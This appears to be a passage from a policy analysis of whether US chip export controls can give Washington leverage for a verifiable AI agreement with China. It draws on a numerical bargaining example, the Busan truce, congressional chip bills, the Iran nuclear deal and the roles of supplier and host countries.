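Amodei and others expect the American lead to provide time for safety work and to make Beijing more willing to negotiate. Goldstein and Salib's plan to threaten "throttling" also relies on the second effect. Chip controls can help in this way only if China wants them gone, believes Washington will lift them once China complies, and expects a worse outcome if it refuses. A government that badly wants chips still has no reason to admit inspectors if it thinks the chips will never arrive, or that it can get them by conceding something else.

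### A bargain that loses value

Suppose the United States offers China five years of unrestricted access to American chips, and in return China limits its largest training runs and opens its data centres to inspectors. The first year of access is worth 100 units to China. Each later year is worth 30 per cent less than the one before, because Chinese factories keep making more and better chips. The limits and inspections delay Chinese projects and expose secrets, which is a loss of 40 units a year.

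| Year | Value of chip access | Cost of limits | China's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 49 | 40 | 9 |
| 4 | 34 | 40 | −6 |
| 5 | 24 | 40 | −16 |
| Total | 277 | 200 | 77 |

China gains 77 from the deal if the US ships the chips immediately. But the US would like to see inspections working before it ships anything. If it waits a year, China loses the most valuable year of access, and the deal is worth 177 − 200 = −23 to China. China would then refuse even if it fully trusted the US to ship the chips later.

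Doubt about relief has much the same effect as delay. If China could not easily leave the agreement, it would sign only if it put the chance of relief, *p*, above about 72 per cent, the level at which 277*p* equals 200.

The United States also has a reason to hesitate, because China would do best to take chips for three years and then leave the deal, for a gain of 99. From the fourth year, the limits hurt China more than the chips help it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, where both sides could gain from a deal but neither can rely on the other to keep it when circumstances change.

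The threat of new restrictions could make the deal worth signing for China. If China expected to lose 15 a year to them unless it signed, signing would save it 75 over five years, and even the delayed version would be worth 52. But Beijing would have to believe that it would face the restrictions if it refused and avoid them if it signed.

The example also counts against extending the lead first and negotiating later. If Washington made the same five-year offer two years from now, it would be worth only 136 to China, well below what China would lose by accepting the limits. That result depends on the assumed 30 per cent. If Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, access to the newest ones could gain value each year. *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites public estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms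 in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026. On those figures, waiting might not weaken the American position.

The burden of the limits matters as much as the value of the chips. Chinese leaders would mind the limits less if they came to fear advanced AI themselves. If the burden fell to 20 a year, the delayed deal would again be worth 77.

### Who in China wants American chips

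Chinese technology companies want advanced US chips. Alibaba and Tencent pressed their government for access after Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins. According to a congressional committee's account of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, the US Commerce Department showed Nvidia the conditions it planned to put on those sales early in 2026. The committee said Nvidia passed the conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which sent back edits, and the lawyer then explained the Chinese companies' position to US agencies (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026).

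The Chinese government, which would have to sign any AI agreement, is much less eager for Nvidia's chips. The day after Trump's announcement, the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of State Security might make buyers explain why Huawei's chips would not meet their needs. The Korea Times reports that Beijing later capped purchases, and that the delay in approving them contributed to a $400 million charge Nvidia took for excess H200 stock. Kyle Chan of Brookings says the more influential officials in Beijing want to wean the country off Nvidia altogether (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*).

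The H200 went on sale in 2024, so China's reluctance to buy it does not show how China would respond to a better offer. Newer Nvidia chips might be more tempting, and chipmaking machines might be the most tempting, because they would speed up China's drive for self-reliance, whereas imported chips could slow it down. The machines would also be the riskiest offer for Washington, since China could keep using them to make chips after leaving the agreement. Even the draft halt treaty, which would free most chip trade between members, would let the United States keep a veto over chipmaking machines.

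Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who heads the AI Policy Network, is more confident that pressure works. He met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in China before the May 2026 summit. He writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that they complained about export controls, limits on remote computing and blacklists, always in that order, and then asked to discuss managing risk. He thinks the 2024 Geneva talks failed because the United States had no leverage, and that it now has some.

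Beall's meetings are good evidence that the controls hurt China, but weaker evidence that the controls produced the interest in managing risk. The main chip controls were already 19 months old when the delegations met in Geneva, and former Biden officials say the Chinese side would make progress on AI safety only if the controls were unwound. The biggest change between the two meetings was in AI itself, as Beall partly acknowledges when he says that Anthropic's Mythos model "made the stakes real". He also wants to tighten the controls while the two countries cooperate on risk, rather than trade them.

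### Minerals and the Busan truce

China can try to get chip controls eased by restricting mineral exports instead of accepting limits on AI. In December 2024 it retaliated against the Biden administration's latest chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. It restricted exports of seven rare-earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and broadened those restrictions in October. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, and its export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

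Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States promised to lower some tariffs, and China promised to relax its mineral controls (Sharma, 2025, *China lifts gallium, germanium export curbs to US amid trade thaw*). The United States also suspended for a year a month-old rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

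The Busan truce is the clearest recent case of the United States giving up an export control in a bargain with China, though the control was new and the United States got minerals in return. Each government had added restrictions during the year and then suspended some of them, which left both close to where they had started. The truce shows that the United States will trade controls when China can hurt it. In any later bargain over chip controls, limits on AI will have to compete with minerals as what the United States seeks in return. China would presumably prefer to offer minerals, because a promise to keep exporting gallium does not require it to let inspectors into its data centres.

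Six weeks after Busan, Trump approved the H200 sales, apparently without getting anything from China in return. Phillips-Robins hoped the administration would still use the chips as leverage by releasing them slowly. The Commerce Department can set the number of chips and the expiry date in each licence, and can revoke the licence at any time, so it could have withheld each batch until China made a concession. Instead, it licensed nearly 900,000 chips in about six months.

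### From Washington to Shenzhen

The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, as Xi arrived for his state visit, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the two sides had extended it to 10 January 2027. In a television interview quoted in *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he said they were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things".

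Chip controls played almost no part in that visit. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States had taken all national security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks. He also said nobody had raised the controls when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI safety in New York. Chan told The Korea Times that this was strange, because Xi had regularly complained to President Biden about them.

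Chan's explanation is that Beijing has grown confident in its own chips. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, also sees domestic pressure on both sides. He thinks neither government can admit to a concession on chips, so neither talks about them. If Chan is right, the controls are losing their value as leverage for an AI agreement. If domestic pressure is the main reason, the controls may still matter a great deal to Beijing, but the two leaders would have trouble justifying any trade to their publics.

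Triolo also warned in September that Chinese officials would regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement and retaliate strongly, probably with rare earths. When the remote-access rule was published on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China's Commerce Ministry said it broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

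Then, on 24 November, China extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, three days before it was due to lapse. The new suspension lasts only until 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that China's general licensing rules and its ban on sales to the American military remain in force. So Beijing chose not to retaliate with minerals but can still do so within weeks. Chan had doubted there would be much reaction, and so far he has been closer to the truth than Triolo.

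New disputes soon followed. On 25 November Washington proposed a 20 per cent tariff on a large share of Chinese goods over excess factory capacity. The rate could reach 40 per cent if talks fail, according to Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) reports that China announced on 30 November that it would require export licences for certain walking and wheeled robots and their parts, and that restrictions on selected AI and biotechnology products are expected to follow. It is unclear whether the robot rule was a response to the chip rule, the proposed tariff or neither.

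Several deadlines now fall close together:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| 29 December | China's export licences for robots take effect |
| 10 January 2027 | The truce ends, including China's pauses on rare-earth controls and a 24 per cent tariff |
| 27 January | China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends |
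| 17 February | Foreign data centres already serving Chinese companies need US licences |
| February or March | The new US tariffs could begin |

AI regulation is reportedly on the Miami agenda, along with trade and Taiwan. With so many trade deadlines ahead, Trump is more likely to use any relief on chips he offers there to extend the truce than to secure limits on AI.

This record doesn't fully support either side of the argument about controls. The AI dialogue with China continued after Washington issued a new control three days before a summit, despite opponents' warnings that controls drive China away from such talks. But no Chinese promise about AI can be traced to the controls, which supporters say bring China closer. Washington has never offered to lift them in exchange for such a promise, so the bargain in the example remains untested.

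### Who decides in Washington

Chinese negotiators would first have to work out which American official could make a promise about chip controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted tighter controls, and the secretary of state and the trade representative supported him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department writes the rules, argued that tighter controls would start a trade war. According to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Trump approved action three times while Lutnick stalled. On 13 November, Bessent complained on television that "Commerce has the pen" (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

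Bessent won that fight, but within hours of the rule's release Trump told reporters that he understood both sides and would "make a decision". A week later Trump helped Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of strict controls, return as head of Nvidia. Huang had resigned during the scandal over the company's links with Megaspeed.

This division gives Beijing an easier way to seek relief than an AI agreement. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says China should "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The H200 decision gives Chinese officials some reason to think this approach could work, which weakens the threat in the numerical example. The November rule weakened the matching promise, because Beijing faced a new restriction while taking part in the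 dialogue.

American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times (*A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026) that he expects the Chinese side to raise them anyway. As long as the American position holds, China can't gain relief from them by agreeing to limits.

### Controls written into law

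Congress may soon take part of the decision away from the president. Eastland reports that its leaders have agreed to attach all three chip bills that Amodei supports to the annual defence package. These are the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, including those of foreign companies. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers the chips themselves and would do the most to limit what a president could offer Beijing.

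As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would end every existing licence to export advanced chips to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after it sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The best chips would face a longer ban, which senators shortened from two years to 18 months in July, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The April text sets the threshold for this ban at a total processing performance of 21,000, just above AMD's MI325X and well below Nvidia's B200. For chips that companies began selling after 1 January 2026, the threshold is 4,800, or as low as 1,600 for chips with enough computing power per unit of area, so Nvidia could not avoid the ban by designing a new chip slightly slower than the MI325X.

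After the bans, the department would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. In the House version, Congress could use that time to block the sale by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The president could veto the resolution, which limits this power. Trump vetoed three such resolutions on arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

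The certificates that must accompany each licence would be a bigger obstacle. One states that the sale will not harm the American advantage over China in total installed computing power. A deal that supplied enough chips to interest Beijing would almost certainly reduce that advantage. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the advantage from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times within a year. An administration could interpret the certificate's wording loosely for a small batch of chips, but for a large one it would probably have to ask Congress to change the law.

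The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* supports this as a way to stop a president from trading the controls away "over dinner". The effect on an AI agreement is mixed. China would have less hope of talking Trump out of the controls, so the threat to keep them would become more believable, but the promise to lift them would become less so unless Congress also specified what China could do to have them lifted. A law that allowed licences once inspectors had confirmed agreed limits would make both the threat and the promise more believable.

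The bills are likely to pass. Congress has approved a defence package every year for half a century, and Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump needs this one to pay for the war with Iran. The next Congress is unlikely to be softer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and many of them want stricter enforcement.

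### Treaties and changes of president

A formal treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 voted. If every Democrat in the new Senate supported an AI treaty, it would still need 11 Republican votes. Trump could instead sign an executive agreement, which does not need Senate approval, and use whatever export-licensing power Congress had left him. His successor could cancel the agreement in January 2029.

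Even a treaty would offer only limited protection. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, three decades after the Senate approved it, by giving six months' notice. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and his own promises would probably last only that long. In the numerical example, China gains 170 from two years of chip access but might lose 200 from five years of limits. An agreement that depended on Trump would therefore have to give China most of its benefit before he left office, or let China drop the limits when its chip access ended.

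### The Iran precedent

China has already been party to a deal in which the United States lifted restrictions in return for inspections. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and let the IAEA monitor what remained. On 16 January 2016 the agency reported that Iran had taken the required steps, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day.

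The Iran nuclear negotiators dealt with the problem of who goes first by starting small. Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran froze the most worrying parts of its nuclear programme and received $4.2 billion of its own blocked oil money in instalments. If either side had stopped, the other would have lost little. Washington and Beijing could do the same with chips, with Washington releasing one batch after each successful round of inspections.

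The later agreement protected the United States against Iranian cheating much better than it protected Iran against an American withdrawal. A procedure called snapback let any of the other parties restore UN sanctions without a veto in the Security Council, and Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. Iran had no comparable guarantee. President Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and he suspended many American sanctions through waivers that needed regular renewal. In May 2018 Trump left the agreement and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began to break those limits the following year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to near weapons grade.

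The comparison suggests that a rival will accept intrusive inspection in return for relief, at least for a time, and that the United States may be the first to break its promise. But a deal with China would differ in ways that change both conclusions. Iran needed to sell oil and could not build its own replacements for the customers and banks it had lost. China is building its own chip industry, so an offer of chips may not stay attractive long enough to support years of inspection. The Iran deal placed no limits on American nuclear work, whereas China would presumably insist on inspecting American data centres, which would make a deal harder to get through Congress. The IAEA already knew how to measure enriched uranium, while the tools for checking AI work are mostly still prototypes.

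China could also rely on an American promise more easily than Iran could, because China can retaliate if America breaks it. Iran could do little to the American economy when Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal, but China could cut off gallium and rare earths. The Busan truce between America and China has lasted more than a year without a treaty, largely because each side can hurt the other's economy.

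Chip exports are also harder to reverse than sanctions relief. The United States could stop Iran's oil sales again within months, but chips delivered to China would keep working for years. China would therefore run less risk of being cheated than Iran did, and the United States would run more, since it could not recover the chips if China expelled the inspectors. Delivering the chips in batches would limit the risk to the United States, provided that each batch was small enough for it to accept losing and large enough to persuade China to let the inspectors back in.

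## Can other states block, evade or support a regime?

Washington could not deliver such batches of chips alone. TSMC would make them in Taiwan, mostly with South Korean memory. If Beijing asked for chipmaking machines instead, Dutch or Japanese officials would have to license the sale. Other countries have data centres where a company could continue work that an agreement prohibited at home. These governments can affect an agreement even if they have no frontier developer.

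### Countries that supply chips and machines

The Netherlands has unusual leverage because ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that in 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of such a machine to China at the last minute. Chinese factories turned to older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They could still make advanced chips, including Huawei's, by exposing each wafer several times, though at higher cost and with more waste.

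In 2023 the Dutch government began to require export licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking machines. The United States then restricted two more models on its own, on the grounds that they contained American parts, and Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty. The Netherlands took over the licensing of both models in September 2024, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports. Dutch officials then decided each case, though the restrictions stayed much as the US government wanted them.

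The MATCH Act, one of the chip bills that Congress plans to attach to the defence package, would reduce that discretion. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions, after which BIS could apply them directly to foreign machines. It would also end servicing of ASML's machines in China, where more than 300 DUV systems are probably running. The Dutch foreign ministry calls the bill's reach abroad "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In 2025, ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China, and its finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent.

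Servicing chipmaking machines now gives the Netherlands more leverage than selling new ones. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months. Critics of the bill expect Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and copy them. Beijing has also threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML might not be able to obey both governments.

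Japan has cooperated without naming China. Since July 2023 it has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, with easier terms for about 40 friendly countries and territories. The United States exempted Japan and the Netherlands when it extended its own equipment rules to more foreign-made machines in December 2024. The MATCH Act's sponsors evidently think both countries' rules are still too loose.

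South Korea is more exposed to pressure from both the United States and China. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales to China of the fast memory used in AI chips, which affected Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies also own large factories in China and need American permission to equip them. In 2025, Washington replaced their open-ended permission with annual approvals. The South Korean government therefore has good reason to comply with existing controls and to lobby against stricter ones.

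Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply either. In 2024, investigators found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Taiwan has resisted Washington mainly over where chip factories should be. In autumn 2025 it rejected an American proposal to make half the chips the United States needs in America and half in Taiwan. Many Taiwanese believe the factories give other countries a reason to defend the island.

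### Countries that rent out computing power

When BIS began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil in November 2026, it warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, lower their status under US export rules or blacklist the companies involved.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). On 12 November 2026, four days before Washington announced its rule, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said a new law would make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Of 117 approved data centre projects, 55 are running (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans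 Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026).

The disclosure rule would cover only chips under US export controls, so a data centre full of Huawei's chips would not have to declare them. The government expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, perhaps after the American licensing deadline of 17 February. Its trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Many operators promised their customers confidentiality, and some provide only the building and may not know who uses the computers inside.

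On 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of companies that import Nvidia's chips into Malaysia. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia had required permits for these chips for more than a year, so either companies were ignoring the requirement or officials were not using the permit records. An international inspectorate that relied on Malaysia's declarations would not know who was importing the chips either.

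Malaysian law may also permit chip purchases that Washington wants to stop. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes Johari as saying that if Speedmatrix, a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, bought chips for its own data centres, he could not see what law would justify an investigation. The government has since said it is checking the company, and a finance minister has promised to comply with the American rules. The bank CIMB estimates that, in the worst case, the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, the largest loss in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

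Singapore says it knows where its chips are, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to help American officials carry out checks there. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use it to evade them. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1 per cent of its chips were used there, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the rest went straight to other countries. Singapore can therefore help inspectors see what its own data centres are doing, but it has much less control over chips that its companies buy and never bring into the country.

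American officials visited Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025 to check its goods and documents. The United States blacklisted several of Megaspeed's affiliates only in November 2026. An inspection is of limited use if the chips can be moved elsewhere afterwards or used remotely by a customer in China.

The rule's exemption for American-owned buyers has annoyed local companies. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore says that "two companies in the same building" could face different rules. Brazil's software association makes the same complaint, and the Brazilian government has set up a task force to assess the damage. The government stresses that the rule requires licences and is not a ban. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026), Washington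 listed Brazil because its data centre industry is growing fast and Huawei runs cloud services there. BIS considers the destination country's export controls and cooperation with the United States when it reviews licence applications, so governments can improve their companies' chances of approval.

The United Arab Emirates has obtained much better terms. In July 2026 BIS moved it into a group of close US allies and let its government agencies and approved companies buy advanced chips without individual licences. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have this access until 6 April 2027. After that, they must apply for approval unless they have become "U.S. companies". EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming one involves.

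The United States gave the UAE access to advanced AI chips mainly for political and commercial reasons. The Commerce Department cited Emirati support for the American war against Iran and the UAE's importance as a trading partner, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* adds the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion. None of these reasons concerns how the UAE regulates frontier training, so other governments may decide that they would gain more from an alliance with Washington than from accepting AI inspectors.

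### Pax Silica and rival memberships

Many of these suppliers and hosts belong to Pax Silica, a partnership the United States launched in December 2025. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore, the UAE, India, Britain and the European Union among its members in June, but not Taiwan. The partnership is not binding, and its main benefit so far is access to shared investment projects.

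On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, which makes protecting AI technology and its infrastructure a shared task. They promised to work together against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience. It also refers to cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", which leaves each government to set its own. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

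Signing gave members little protection from Washington. The next day, the United States announced the remote-access rule, which listed Singapore as a diversion risk and left Israeli chip designers without automatic authorisation. Kevin Chen of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore argues that the United States is increasingly willing to act alone on chips even when this hurts its partners (Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*). If he is right, partners will hesitate to build a long-term inspection system that depends on American promises, for much the same reason as China.

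The United States also wants Pax Silica members to stay out of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A State Department draft letter described in The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* says Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. The draft is addressed to the 35 governments that signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June. Reuters saw the draft in August but could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change.

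Kazakhstan signed both agreements within three weeks. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London defence institute RUSI, explains that the country needs technology from both powers. Its two national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first was delayed while the country waited for an American licence. The government now plans a $10 billion site with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips. China supplies other parts of Kazakhstan's AI industry. In return, Kazakhstan offers Washington critical minerals and a trade route across the Caspian Sea. It has also proposed hosting the Chinese organisation's first meeting, which would give Beijing a useful partner in Central Asia.

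RUSI counts Kazakhstan as the only member of both groups, although The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also lists Qatar among the founders of China's group. If Washington forced Kazakhstan to choose, the site's chip licences would give Washington strong leverage, but Kazakhstan would still border China and trade with it. A forced choice would also deprive any later US-China agreement of a country that both governments already accept as a partner and that could host meetings or test inspections.

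### What an agreement between two powers would need

The United States and China can run an incident channel or compare safety tests on their own. They could probably also limit the largest training runs for a year or two, because their companies lead the field and each government can order its own companies not to train abroad. The draft halt treaty paper estimates that other developers would catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused, which suggests that such a limit would need more members by then.

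Even a short limit would need help from host countries if Washington or Beijing suspected the other of cheating abroad. Kazakhstan's planned site would have 100,000 chips. If they were no faster than H100s, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and the chips Kazakhstan wants are much faster. Neither Washington nor Beijing could inspect the building without Kazakhstan's consent. They could probably get it if they asked together, since few host governments could do without both suppliers. A host would be more likely to refuse if one of the two privately encouraged it to.

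Any deal that tracked new chips or changed who could buy them would need the cooperation of supplier countries. The Dutch and South Korean governments would probably welcome looser trade with China, because their companies would gain sales. A cap on the world's chip production, which the halt treaty allows, would hurt the same companies. Taiwan would have a more serious worry, that two larger powers might bargain over its main industry without consulting it. It could refuse to cooperate, but its dependence on American weapons would make a long refusal difficult.

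### What middle powers could do alone

Other states can most easily help by testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute already evaluates American and Chinese models. In November 2024 nine countries, including the United States but not China, and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes, which has since run joint tests of AI agents. In 2025 Singapore hosted a conference where American and Chinese scientists helped write a shared list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. Such work can give governments evidence of danger that does not come from a rival, but institutes without legal powers depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

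States with large markets can demand more of developers. The EU can impose safety duties on American developers without the US government's agreement. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the model off the European market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety duties on the largest models, but its maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) is too small to matter to a frontier developer.

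A company can avoid these rules by keeping a model off the European market. That would protect Europeans from some dangerous products but would not stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from using the model to build its successor. The United States also treats some allies' digital rules as unfair trade barriers. Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, describes allies weighing their ties with Washington against building AI industries of their own, and cites European, Japanese and Australian plans to support local companies. A government with its own AI companies to support may become less willing to restrict the technology.

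Britain relies more on expertise than on market rules. It hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, where the United States and China signed the same declaration. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the final statement. Britain said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Britain and the EU could pool testing and market access in one agreement, but so far they have preferred to keep separate systems.

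Amadori, Alfour and colleagues argued in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that other countries could agree to ban the most dangerous research without waiting for the United States or China, then use their combined economic weight to press both to do the same. In theory, they have plenty of leverage. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stopped supplying chipmaking machines, memory and chips, neither leading power could expand its frontier data centres for long.

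The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have the most leverage because they supply chips and the machines that make them, but they would also find it hardest to use. ASML's machines contain American parts, and South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. An embargo would also leave millions of existing chips running, so the leading developers could continue while the suppliers lost their largest customers. Without the suppliers, a treaty would look more like the nuclear weapons ban that took effect in 2021, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. It would not restrain the projects its members feared, but it could still establish definitions and train inspectors for a later agreement.

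Host countries could take a smaller step sooner. Singapore, for example, could invite Chinese engineers and American officials to test location checks and power sensors in a commercial data centre. Both teams would then have a working site without either country having to open its own first.
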